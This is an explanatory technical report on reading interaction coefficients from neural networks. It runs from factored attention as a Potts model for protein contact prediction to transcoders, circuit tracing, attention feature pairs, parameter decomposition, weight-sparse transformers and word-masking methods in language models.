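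Suppose we mask position i and ask how likely symbol a is there. The candidate sequences differ only at position i, so every term that doesn't involve i cancels. This leaves

p(sᵢ = a | the other symbols) = exp(Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ(a, sⱼ)) / Σ_b exp(Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ(b, sⱼ)),

which is a softmax of summed pair terms.

Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping of attention mechanisms to a generalized Potts model*, showed that a simplified attention layer has the same form. In this version, known as factored attention, the attention weight Aᵢⱼ depends only on the two positions, and the value depends only on the symbol. The score of symbol a at the masked position is then

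Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ V(a, sⱼ),

where V is a trained table of symbols against symbols. Comparing the two expressions gives Jᵢⱼ(a, b) = AᵢⱼV(a, b). If position 5 has an attention weight of 0.3 on position 40, and V has a 2 for lysine with glutamate, the coupling between lysine at 5 and glutamate at 40 is 0.6. With several heads, we add up their contributions.

The Potts coupling between state a at site i and state b at site j has one value, but a trained layer gives two estimates of it, AᵢⱼV(a, b) and AⱼᵢV(b, a). If they disagree, no single Potts model produces all the masked predictions, and researchers usually average the two estimates.

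The couplings also depend on a convention, as they did with the 0/1 and ±1 codings. Adding a constant to all entries of Jᵢⱼ for one symbol at j shifts the scores of all candidates at i equally, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. A common choice is to make every row and column of each table sum to zero, which with two symbols is the ±1 coding.

Factored attention needs far fewer parameters than a full Potts model. With 100 positions and 20 symbols, a Potts model has 4,950 pairs of positions with 400 couplings each, or about 2 million couplings in total. An attention head with one 100 by 100 position table and one 20 by 20 symbol table has 10,400 parameters, so 32 heads have about 333,000. Factored attention needs fewer because it uses the same symbol tables for every pair of positions. The restricted Boltzmann machine with Gaussian hidden units also compresses Potts couplings, but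 it doesn't separate positions from symbols.

### Recovering known couplings

Rende and colleagues also proved that training factored attention to fill in blanks minimises the same loss as pseudo-likelihood, the established method of fitting each variable given the others. So with enough data from a Potts model of this form, the layer's couplings approach the true ones.

To test this, Rende and colleagues drew 3,000 sequences from a Potts model with 20 positions and 20 symbols, in which each pair of positions either interacted or didn't. One layer of factored attention reached the lowest possible loss and recovered the table of interacting positions. One layer of a standard transformer did neither, though its attention weights partly resembled the true table. Three standard layers predicted better than one, but there was no obvious way to combine their attention weights into one table. Letting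 the factored layer's attention depend even slightly on the symbols made its predictions worse.

The test favoured factored attention because the data came from a model with exactly its structure. Rende and colleagues also solved a simplified Gaussian version mathematically. In that version, the error on new data first rose as they added sequences, peaked when there were as many sequences as positions, and then fell.

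### Contacts in proteins

Predicting protein contacts, which already relies on fitted couplings, is a natural application of position-only attention. Biologists align related proteins so that position 40, for example, plays the same role in every sequence. In ordinary text, the fortieth words of two documents are unrelated.

Bhattacharya, Thomas and colleagues compared the two models on 748 protein families in *Interpreting Potts and Transformer Protein Models Through the Lens of Simplified Attention* (2022; 2020 preprint titled *Single layers of attention suffice to predict protein contacts*). They reduced each pair's coupling table to a single score, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and corrected the scores for a known bias. Among pairs at least six positions apart, they then counted how many of the L highest-scoring pairs were real contacts, where L is the number of positions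 in the protein.

The median share of correct predictions was 0.47 for the Potts model and 0.46 for factored attention. ProtBERT-BFD, a 30-layer transformer trained on a large protein database, reached 0.48 and did better than the others on families with fewer than 256 sequences. Its result came from averaging the six attention heads that best matched known structures, so it wasn't purely unsupervised.

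A single layer of standard attention did worse for families of every size. Bhattacharya and colleagues computed its attention weights from the positions alone, without amino acids, so they may have missed some of what the layer had learned.

Factored attention needed 256 heads to match the Potts model on the L strongest pairs, but 128 were enough for the strongest L/5. For one protein, four heads found nearly the same top L/5 contacts with 300 times fewer parameters. However, training took nearly 10,000 steps instead of about 100, and the top L contacts were much worse.

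Contact prediction shows whether the right pairs have strong couplings, not whether the 400 numbers in each table are right. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that adding heads beyond 256 no longer improved contact prediction, but the full coupling tables kept getting closer to the Potts model's up to 512 heads. So two models can predict contacts equally well and have different couplings.

Caredda and Pagnani (2025), in *Direct coupling analysis and the attention mechanism*, ignored the symbol tables and added up the attention weights of all heads for each pair of positions. Across nine protein families, these sums predicted contacts about as well as the full couplings. The position tables therefore contain most of the information about where the contacts are, but the symbol tables are needed to determine a coupling's sign and the amino acids involved. Individual heads were hard to interpret,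 and only the combined table clearly resembled the protein's structure.

Caredda and Pagnani write each position table as a product of two narrow matrices, so the number of parameters grows in proportion to the protein's length instead of its square. Predictions were best with 5% to 20% as many parameters as a full Potts model. Matching the full model's parameter count made predictions noticeably worse, probably because factored attention, unlike the usual pseudo-likelihood fit, has many local optima. Training runs from different starting points shared a core of contacts but differed slightly in the rest, so they combined 20 runs.

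The symbol tables seem to describe amino acids in general rather than one family. Bhattacharya and colleagues trained them on a single protein family, then kept them fixed while training position tables for the other 747. Caredda and Pagnani report that this did not reduce accuracy. They also trained one set of symbol tables on several families at once, with similar results.

### Predicting the next symbol instead

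Many language models predict each symbol from the earlier ones instead of filling in blanks. Caredda and Pagnani built a version of factored attention that also predicts from earlier symbols, and its tables are no longer couplings.

An example with three on/off symbols shows why. Let the first two be independent coin flips, and let the third be on with a score of 2s₁ + 2s₂, compared with a score of 0 for being off. The log-probability of all three is

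2s₁s₃ + 2s₂s₃ − ln(1 + exp(2s₁ + 2s₂)) + constant.

The last term comes from the softmax denominator. Apart from its sign, it equals the hidden-unit contribution we worked out earlier for a restricted Boltzmann machine with the same weights. Symbols 1 and 2 therefore have a coupling of −0.457, although the attention table has no entry linking them. With more symbols, the denominator produces couplings of every order. In the fill-in-the-blank version, the denominator doesn't affect the couplings because we read them from the numerator of each masked prediction.

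To find contacts with the next-symbol version, Caredda and Pagnani therefore ran the four-combination test (described at the start) on its log-probability instead of reading its weights. This was clearly less accurate than the fill-in-the-blank version for many of the nine families.

### When attention depends on content

In standard attention, a position's score depends on the symbol there. Changing one symbol therefore changes the softmax denominator, which changes the attention weights of all the other positions.

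Suppose a head predicts a masked symbol from three other positions, each holding a 0 or a 1. A position with a 1 has score 2 and value 1, and a position with a 0 has score 0 and value 0. Since e² is about 7.39, the output with n ones is

7.39n / (7.39n + 3 − n).

For n from 0 to 3, this gives 0, 0.787, 0.937 and 1. The coefficient for two ones is therefore 0.937 − 2 × 0.787, or about −0.64, and the coefficient for all three is about 0.55. These interactions between positions would be zero if the scores didn't depend on the symbols, because the output would then rise by 1/3 at each step. With more positions, there are terms of every order up to the number of positions. The output feeds into the scores for the masked symbol, so each term also involves that symbol, which makes the three-position term a fourth-order interaction.

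### Path expansion

Content-dependent attention doesn't make the weights unreadable, but what we can read is more limited. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, studied small language models made only of attention layers. They multiplied out the matrices along every path from an input token to the score of the next token. In a model with one attention layer, the score of next token c when the current token is b is

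D(b, c) + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰⱼ Oʰ(aⱼ, c),

where aⱼ is the token at position j and Aʰⱼ is head h's attention weight on it. The table D belongs to the direct path that skips the attention layer, so it can only describe which tokens tend to follow each other. Each head also has a table Oʰ, which gives the effect of a token on the prediction if the head attends to it, and a table Qʰ(b, a), which gives the attention score of an earlier token a when the current token is b. All three tables come from the weights alone, apart from some details about how the model encodes positions and rescales vectors.

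If we run the model once on a text and then hold its attention weights fixed, the scores are a linear function of the tokens. This function has the same form as factored attention, except that its position table is valid only for that text. For any other text, we need Qʰ and the softmax to recompute the attention weights.

Elhage and colleagues looked for large entries in the tables and found patterns they call skip-trigrams, in which an earlier token and the current token together make a certain next token more likely. One example is "keep … in mind". A head represents this three-way effect as a product of two pair effects: how strongly "in" attends to "keep", and how much "keep" raises the probability of "mind". Because of this product form, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of the errors "keep … in bay" and "keep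 … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in the expanded weights, where one can predict them without running the model.

The tables are hard to survey as a whole because, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues summarised the O tables by their eigenvalues, which tend to be positive when a head copies tokens, because copying raises the probability of the tokens the head attends to. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were mostly copying, and inspection of the tables supported this. But positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the probability of some tokens when the head attends to them.

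Single entries can also mislead. An entry may be zero because another head already has the same effect. Entries of Qʰ for different current tokens aren't comparable, because adding a constant to all the scores for one current token doesn't change the softmax output.

A second attention layer adds paths that go through two heads. With 12 heads per layer, there is one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 through two heads, or 169 in total. Twelve such layers would have about 23 trillion paths. The second layer's attention scores also depend on the output of the first layer, so the Q tables need their own expansion. This dependence lets the model form "induction heads", which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues found them only in models with at least two attention layers.

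"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports much less success with feedforward layers, which path expansion alone doesn't break down. Later work on full language models applies similar matrix products to dictionary features instead of tokens.

### The order in which transformers learn interactions

Factored attention is also useful for studying standard transformers. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) stacks several factored layers and squares the outputs between them. One layer has only pairwise interactions. With two, the masked symbol's score contains products of two other symbols, so interactions reach third order. Each additional layer doubles the maximum number of other symbols in a product, so n layers allow interactions up to order 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1.

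They first trained such networks on artificial 20-symbol sequences whose log-probability had only fourth-order terms. One layer did as well as the best pairwise model, two layers matched the best third-order model, and three layers captured the full fourth-order structure. The loss of the three-layer network fell in stages, levelling off first near the pairwise optimum and then near the third-order one.

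During training, the last layer changed first, then the second, then the first. A calculation for two layers suggests why. The last layer has a direct connection to the input, so it can learn pairwise effects on its own. The training signal for the first layer is multiplied by the weights of both layers, so it is tiny when all the weights start near zero.

For real text, Rende and colleagues used TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They trained factored networks with two, four and six layers, which allow interactions up to orders 3, 9 and 33 respectively. They then used each network to rewrite 620 stories, producing "clones" of the data with a limited interaction order. They also trained a standard four-layer transformer on the original stories and measured how well it filled in blanks in each clone.

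Early in training, the loss fell equally on all the clones. On the third-order clone, it barely fell after about the first 10,000 steps. On the ninth-order clone, it levelled off at around 30,000 steps, and on the 33rd-order clone it was still falling when training ended at 100,000. A small transformer trained to predict the next token and a transformer trained on Wikipedia articles showed similar patterns. Rende and colleagues conclude that transformers learn low-order interactions first.

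This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't measure interaction coefficients in the transformer. The clones from deeper networks also resemble real stories more closely in other ways. A third-order clone contains passages like "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball". We would expect a transformer that is getting better at real English to stop improving earliest on such text, whatever makes it unrealistic. The clones may also retain some higher-order structure from the stories they started as, a limitation of the sampling that Rende and colleagues acknowledge. The artificial data give cleaner evidence, but only for factored attention.

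### Recovering couplings by changing the input

Protein models with many standard attention layers have no pair tables to read, but we can still measure how one position affects another. In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) developed the categorical Jacobian to do this. They try each of the 20 amino acids at each position, one substitution at a time, and record how the model's scores for all 20 change at every position. A protein with 100 positions requires about 2,000 runs and yields a table of 4 million numbers.

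In a Potts model, changing the symbol at j from b to b′ changes the score of a at i by Jᵢⱼ(a, b′) − Jᵢⱼ(a, b). The method therefore recovers the couplings exactly, up to the usual choice of convention. If there are also third-order terms, the change depends on the symbols at other positions, and the table is valid only for the protein we started with.

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to a 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, a protein transformer. For each of 1,431 proteins, they took the L/2 strongest pairs among positions far apart in the sequence, where L is the protein's length. On average, 80% of these pairs were real contacts. A linear model fitted to an alignment of each protein's relatives reached 67%, and a predictor trained on known structures, using ESM-2's attention weights, reached 87%. Swapping whole amino acids, as the method does, gave much more accurate contacts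 than nudging the numerical input slightly, so an ordinary derivative at one point would have missed much of what the model had learned.

A further experiment suggests that ESM-2's pair effects depend on many other amino acids. Zhang and colleagues masked a whole protein except for two segments of 11 amino acids that touch in the folded structure, then gradually revealed the amino acids next to them. In one protein, the predictor trained on known structures recovered none of the contacts with 13 extra amino acids revealed on each side, and all of them with 14. Among segment pairs for which it recovered at least half of the contacts, 64% to 82%, depending on the distance between the segments, had a jump of more than half from a single extra amino acid. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ESM-2 stores pairwise dependencies that apply only when it recognises the surrounding sequence. In this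 report's terms, these are high-order interactions, and a pair table captures only their effect in one protein.

Attention weights take less computation to obtain, because they need only one run of the model per protein. *Predicting RNA Structure Utilizing Attention from Pretrained Language Models* reports that in some heads of ESM-2, up to 95.8% of the attention weights matched pairs in contact. These are the best heads in a large model, and finding them requires comparison with known structures. Attention weights also don't show which pairs of amino acids are favoured.

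The categorical Jacobian was noisy on RNA language models, according to *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL*. The paper's alternative, REDIAL, perturbs the model's internal representation of the sequence and measures the response, which gave a clearer signal. REDIAL also revealed signs of memorisation in common tests of RNA structure prediction, so accurate contact predictions in those tests are weaker evidence that a model has learned general rules about which positions interact.

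## Transformer language models: approximate interactions between learned features

Nobody has a usable formula for the interaction coefficients of a full transformer, for two reasons. Some parts of the network aren't polynomials, so they have no finite list of coefficients. Where an exact formula exists, it usually has far too many terms to read.

### Why there is no formula

At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to this vector. Softmax attention is the most obvious obstacle to expanding the whole computation because, as we saw, even one head attending to three positions produces interactions of every available order.

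Normalisation layers also create interactions, which are easier to overlook. Before each attention or feedforward layer, a transformer rescales the residual stream, typically by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries. For the vector (1, 0) this divisor is 0.707, so the first entry becomes 1.41. For (1, 1) the first entry stays at 1, and for (1, 3) it falls to 0.45. The second entry therefore affects the first even though no weight connects them. Because the divisor contains a square root, this rescaling can't be written exactly as a finite polynomial either.

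The feedforward layers add their own activation functions, often gated ones, which a polynomial can only approximate. Even if we replaced all of these parts, depth would still be a problem. A bilinear attention layer multiplies the degree by five and a bilinear feedforward layer doubles it, so each pair multiplies the maximum degree by ten, and four pairs reach degree 10,000.

A finite polynomial does exist if we treat the tokens as features, because there are only finitely many texts of a given length. We could choose a reference token for each position and give every other token an on/off variable. But computing the coefficients would require running the model rather than reading its weights. There would also be about 12 trillion pairs of variables for a text of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000.

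### A formula too large to read

The second difficulty is the number of interactions, which is a problem even in a layer with an exact formula. Suppose a bilinear layer receives 100,000 dictionary features. Its interaction matrix gives the coefficient of any pair, but there are about 5 billion pairs for each output feature. With 100,000 output features, the total is about 500 trillion coefficients.

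Most of these terms are irrelevant to any particular text. If 100 features are active at a position, only 4,950 pairs can contribute there. But which features are active together depends on the data, so even with an exact formula, we need data to tell which terms matter. The practical methods both replace or freeze the parts that aren't polynomials and use sparsity to reduce the number of terms.

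### Transcoders and the weights between features

A dictionary feature usually depends on a great many hidden units of a feedforward layer, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, get around this by training a substitute for the layer. Their transcoder is much wider than the original but has few active units at a time. It computes

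z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), output = W_dec z + b_dec.

Training makes the output match the original layer's output, while an L1 penalty keeps most entries of z at zero. Each entry of z is a feature with two vectors. Its encoder vector, a row of W_enc, determines which inputs activate it. When active, the feature adds its decoder vector, a column of W_dec, to the residual stream.

Later layers receive the sum of everything that earlier layers added. Leaving normalisation and attention aside, feature i therefore contributes

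zᵢ × (decoderᵢ · encoderⱼ)

to the input of a later feature j. The activation zᵢ depends on the text, but the dot product comes from the transcoders' weights alone and is the same for every text. If it is 0.7 and the earlier feature has activation 3, the later feature's input rises by 2.1.

This dot product describes the effect of one feature on another, so it isn't yet an interaction coefficient. Interactions arise where several such connections feed into the same ReLU. Suppose two earlier features, each either 0 or 1, both have a connection of 2 to a later feature whose bias is −3. The later feature's activation is ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 3), which is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise, so the coefficient of x₁x₂ is 1. With a bias of zero, the same connections would produce no interaction, so we need the bias as well as the connections to calculate the coefficient.

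One can also score each token in the model's vocabulary, without using any text, by taking the dot product of a feature's encoder vector and the vector the model assigns to that token. For one feature in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature seems to detect Eastern European surnames.

To see how far such clues go, Dunefsky and colleagues picked features at random and tried to work out what activates them without reading any of the texts that do. In one case they traced connections back to semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. They guessed that the feature detects semicolons inside citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and found they were right when they read the texts. They had used activations on the unread texts to decide which connections to follow, so the guess wasn't based on weights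 alone. This is still a better test than reading the texts first and then finding connections that fit them.

They checked faithfulness by putting transcoders into models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and measuring how much worse the models predicted text. At a given sparsity, the loss was equal to or lower than with sparse autoencoders. The results were less reassuring on one task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. One feedforward layer matters a lot for this task. With fewer than 24 features left in that layer, the transcoder did better than the same number of original hidden units. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply, and even the complete transcoder did not match the original layer.

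### Weights that connect features that never meet

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, applied a similar method to much larger dictionaries. Each feature in its cross-layer transcoders receives input at one layer and contributes to the feedforward outputs of that layer and all later ones. The weight between two features, called a virtual weight, is the dot product of the later feature's encoder vector with the sum of the earlier feature's decoder vectors for the layers in between.

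They trained one such transcoder with 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and another with 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The substitute for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident.

Many of the largest virtual weights made no sense. For example, a feature that makes the model name a game had many of its strongest connections to features that were hard to interpret or not clearly related to games. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. A model has far more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be perpendicular, and nearly every pair has a nonzero dot product.

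A rough calculation shows how large these accidental weights can be. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.04. But if we compare one direction with 10 million others, the largest cosine will be nearly 0.2 by chance. Such a weight has no effect if the two features are never active together, and we can't tell from the weights whether they are.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiply each virtual weight V by a statistic from real text:

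V × average(aᵢaⱼ) / average(aⱼ),

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of the earlier and later features. The fraction is the earlier feature's average activation, counting most heavily the positions where the later feature is strongly active. A weight of 0.2 between features that never occur together gets a score of 0. A weight of 0.05 gets a score of 0.2 if the fraction is 4. Sorting by this score instead removed many of the unrelated connections of the game feature and kept sensible ones, such as its link to a feature for Ultimate frisbee.

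Besides removing noise, the statistic gives high scores to some tiny virtual weights because their features occur together very often, so the ranking can reflect the data more than the network. Suppression is a worse problem. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together and the score is 0, however strong the connection. This is a serious gap for a study of interactions, because a term like "unless the text is a quotation" is an interaction with a negative sign.

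The other way to reduce interference is to study a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features were then easy to interpret. Some features were active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and these connected to features for sums ending in 5. A 6-and-9 feature is itself a learned interaction, since neither digit alone determines the last digit of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the 6-and-9 features while Haiku was adding 36 and 59, its answers spread over a range of about five numbers.

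### Freezing what the transcoder can't replace

Virtual weights omit every effect that passes through attention. To include these effects, Ameisen and colleagues run the model on one text and fix its attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from that run. They also add back the transcoder's reconstruction errors. Each feature's input is then exactly a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors, which they draw as a graph.

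These adjustments guarantee that the substitute's output matches the original's exactly, even if the transcoder is poor and the errors supply most of the output. A more informative test is whether the graph predicts what happens when someone changes a feature in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues removed individual features and compared the effects on later features with the influence that the graph assigned them. The rank correlation was 0.72.

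They also made the same change in the substitute and the original and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the error was already considerable and grew over the following layers. A large part of the reason may be that the substitute's normalisation divisors are frozen, so it does not scale down a change that makes the residual stream longer.

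Freezing also removes interactions. If a word matters because it redirects attention to another word, the graph shows the information carried from that other word but not why attention went there. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Haiku linked the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction "Sally". It omitted the role of the repeated "Aunt", which directs attention to the earlier "Sally".

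Cross-layer features also risk misrepresenting the computation because they skip steps. On a prompt about capital cities, using a separate transcoder for each layer gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while a cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read, but it can't represent how Copenhagen and Denmark features also reinforced each other along the chain.

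### Attention scores as sums of feature pairs

The missing part is fairly accessible because softmax comes last. Before softmax, a head's score for a pair of positions is the product of two linear functions, one applied to each position's residual stream, which is the same structure as a bilinear layer.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use it to explain why a head attends where it does. They write the residual stream at each position as a sum of dictionary features plus a constant and an error. If aᵢ and bⱼ are the feature activations at the query and key positions, and dᵢ and dⱼ are the features' directions, the score contains

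Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ (dᵢᵀ W dⱼ),

where W combines the head's query and key matrices. The number in brackets is a true interaction coefficient: it multiplies a product of two features, and we can compute it from the directions and the weights. The remaining terms involve the constants and errors, and together they add up to the whole score. Normalisation still has to be frozen, and in models that rotate queries and keys according to their positions, W also depends on the distance between the two tokens.

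An attention head again has too many coefficients to list: 256 million for a dictionary of 16,000 features. A LessWrong post, *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams*, uses a dictionary of this size to study a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) turns feature pairs into a weighted list of rules. Each rule makes an output feature more or less likely when the text contains a matching pattern. Kamath and colleagues instead list the largest products for one text, which requires only the features active at two positions.

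One example comes from asking Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" Some attention heads had a positive coefficient for yellow with banana and a negative one for red with banana, while others had the opposite signs. The first group helped to produce "Yes" and the second "No", so the model seemed to check directly whether the two words fit, without first working out a banana's colour. The same heads seemed to play similar roles in judging whether 18 + 5 = 23.

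To test this, the researchers reduced a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, but only in the input these heads use to compute their queries. Attention shifted from one group of heads to the other, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Changing a "No" to a "Yes" took a stronger intervention. This is good evidence that the feature pairs affect the answer, but the researchers used the method on a handful of chosen prompts, and we don't know how often it works.

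One attention head can also contain several separate interactions. In a text about "Aunt Mary Sue", Haiku's attention score from a later "Mary" to "Sue" came partly from a "Mary" feature paired with a "token after Mary" feature, and partly from a pair of features for the names of aunts and uncles. The cross terms between the two pairs were weak, so no single pattern at each position could explain the score.

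The score at one position still doesn't determine its attention weight, because softmax also uses the scores at the other positions. In the earlier example, scores of 2, 0 and 0 gave the first position an attention weight of 0.787. Raising the second score to 2 lowers that weight to 0.468, although every feature product at the first position is unchanged. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at all positions by hand, but they have no automatic way to find which competing positions matter.

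To connect the scores to the rest of the computation, the researchers put a dictionary at every layer and analysed one layer at a time, because the number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They used sparse autoencoders because transcoder-based alternatives accumulated more error. With sparse autoencoders, however, effects that pass through feedforward layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the text under study.

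### Splitting the weights themselves

Transcoders have weights we can read, but these aren't the original network's weights. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to write the original weights as a sum of components, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input.

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for an input. It then runs the network using only the sum of the most important components and trains them to reproduce the original output. Each component is as large as the whole network, so the method requires a lot of computation. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes a method for the same purpose that uses smaller components. It splits each weight matrix into pieces of the form uvᵀ, where v is the input direction a piece responds to and u is the direction it adds to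 the output. A second network is trained to predict which pieces matter for an input, and training randomly weakens the other pieces to check that the output doesn't depend on them.

VPD, the method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), adds a harder check. As well as removing random combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces, it searches for the combination whose removal does the most damage. Removing all of them at once is too weak a test because their effects can cancel. If one piece adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so both look unimportant, but removing either one alone changes the output by 5. This kind of cancellation also misled NID's scores, and VPD's training penalises it.

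Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces were in use across its 24 matrices, and an average position needed 205 of them. The table gives the loss with different pieces present, along with the share of the original training after which the model had been equally good:

| Pieces present | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
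| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with any importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The pieces add up to nearly the original weights, but the few chosen for each input leave out a noticeable part of what the model does. The predictions differ even more under the search for damaging combinations, with a KL divergence from the original model's predictions of 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable, but they acknowledge that the decomposition is "clearly not at all robust" to the longer search.

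The benefit for reading interactions is clearest in attention. A query piece and a key piece affect the attention score through the dot product of their output directions, rotated according to the distance between the tokens. The model's second layer used 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, which makes 720 pairs per head. A person can inspect all of these, whereas the 256 million pairs of dictionary features are too many to inspect. The measure comes entirely from the weights except for its sign, which depends on whether each piece is usually active in a positive or a negative direction.

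In several heads, one pair of query and key pieces interacted strongly for nearby tokens and more weakly as distance grew. Removing its query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query piece had little effect. So several heads shared a behaviour that researchers usually assign to one. Another query piece, active on forms of "to be", interacted with key pieces for "it" and "there", which helps the model recognise phrases such as "there is".

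For feedforward layers, Bushnaq and colleagues have only a crude measure of interaction, whereas the interaction matrix of a bilinear layer gives the interactions exactly. Their measure multiplies how strongly two pieces connect to the same hidden units by how often both are important and active. In the first layer, most pairs scored low, and many of the high scores came from a few pieces that interacted with almost all the others. A high score shows that two pieces meet at a nonlinearity, but not that their joint effect reaches the output. The score also has no sign.

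### Decomposing larger models

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried to extend parameter decomposition to models with billions of parameters. VPD evaluates a piece partly by its effect on the model's final output, which gives a weak training signal for a matrix many layers earlier. Their method, ASPD, instead compares the pieces' combined output with the matrix's output. It also ties each piece to one dictionary feature and switches the piece on only when that feature is active.

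The comparison covered one matrix in each of three models. A language model received four texts on which one piece was active and one text on which another piece was active, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder-style decomposition | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
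| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

VPD's pieces were close to meaningless on the two larger models, even when Cao and colleagues ignored weak activations, which should have helped VPD. In the 67-million-parameter model, its pieces had been about as coherent as transcoder features, so VPD seems to scale badly. Cao and colleagues also deleted pieces from the weights to change a chosen feature. On Qwen-3-8B, deleting ASPD's pieces was 6.7 times as well targeted as deleting random pieces, and deleting VPD's pieces was slightly less well targeted than deleting random ones.

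But ASPD gave up some of parameter decomposition's advantages. Its training doesn't require the pieces to add up to the original matrix, or to survive removal in every combination. They only have to reproduce the matrix's output on typical data. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their approach, so the distinction between reading the original weights and reading a trained substitute has become less clear.

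To find interactions between pieces in successive matrices, they multiply the dot product u₁ · v₂ by the first piece's average contribution when the second is active. Like the score for virtual weights, this combines a number from the weights with a statistic from text, so it should also miss pieces that switch others off.

GPT-2 small is the only model in which Cao and colleagues decomposed every layer, splitting 72 matrices into 442,368 pieces. They studied a well-known task in which a sentence mentions two people and repeats one name, and the model must supply the other. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that detect the repeated name and a later head that steers attention away from it. The interaction scores linked pieces of the detecting heads to pieces of the later head, and deleting one pair of query and key pieces strongly suppressed the later head's usual attention pattern.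 Because the circuit was largely known in advance, the result confirms that the method can find such a circuit, but not that it would have found an unknown one.

### Training with few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI avoid the decomposition problem by training transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. A hidden unit with 768 incoming weights can combine 294,528 pairs of inputs, while a unit with four can combine only six.

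These models still have a softmax, activation functions and multiple layers, so they have no closed form either. But the part responsible for a simple task can be small enough to follow by hand. To find it, the researchers remove as much of the network as they can while the model still performs the task. This also tests the remaining circuit, which has to work alone. The circuit's connections are the model's actual weights, and data are needed only to decide which ones to keep.

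Sparser models were easier to understand but less capable for their size. Larger models improved this trade-off, but keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remained difficult. As with bilinear layers, the method explains a model built to be interpretable. Explaining an existing dense model also requires linking the sparse model to it, and the results for that step were preliminary.

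### Finding interactions by masking words

SPEX and ProxySPEX, two methods from 2025, use a model's outputs rather than its weights. They hide different combinations of words in one text and record how the output changes. The output is exactly a finite polynomial in on/off variables, one per word, whatever happens inside the network. Suppose a review scores +1 for positive sentiment when only "good" is visible, −1 when "not" and "good" are both visible, and 0 otherwise. The coefficient of the pair is −1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −2.

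A text of 100 words has 2¹⁰⁰ coefficients, or about 10³⁰. SPEX and ProxySPEX both assume that only a few of them are large. SPEX chooses which combinations of words to hide so that each large coefficient leaves a recognisable pattern in the outputs, then identifies these coefficients using techniques from error-correcting codes. ProxySPEX fits a set of decision trees to the outputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. It needs fewer model runs than SPEX because a high-order interaction in a language model tends to come with lower-order ones among the same words.

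The recovered terms are easy to check, because they should predict the model's output for combinations of hidden words that a method hasn't tried. These methods don't need to freeze or replace any part of the model, so the coefficients include every effect of attention and normalisation. The methods also work on commercial models whose weights are secret.

However, the features are visible words instead of learned directions, and the coefficients don't show where in the network the words are combined. The coefficients also reflect the model's behaviour on texts with missing words, which it may treat differently from ordinary writing. They apply to only one text, so we can't tell from a large coefficient for "not" and "good" in one review whether the model would combine them in the same way in another.
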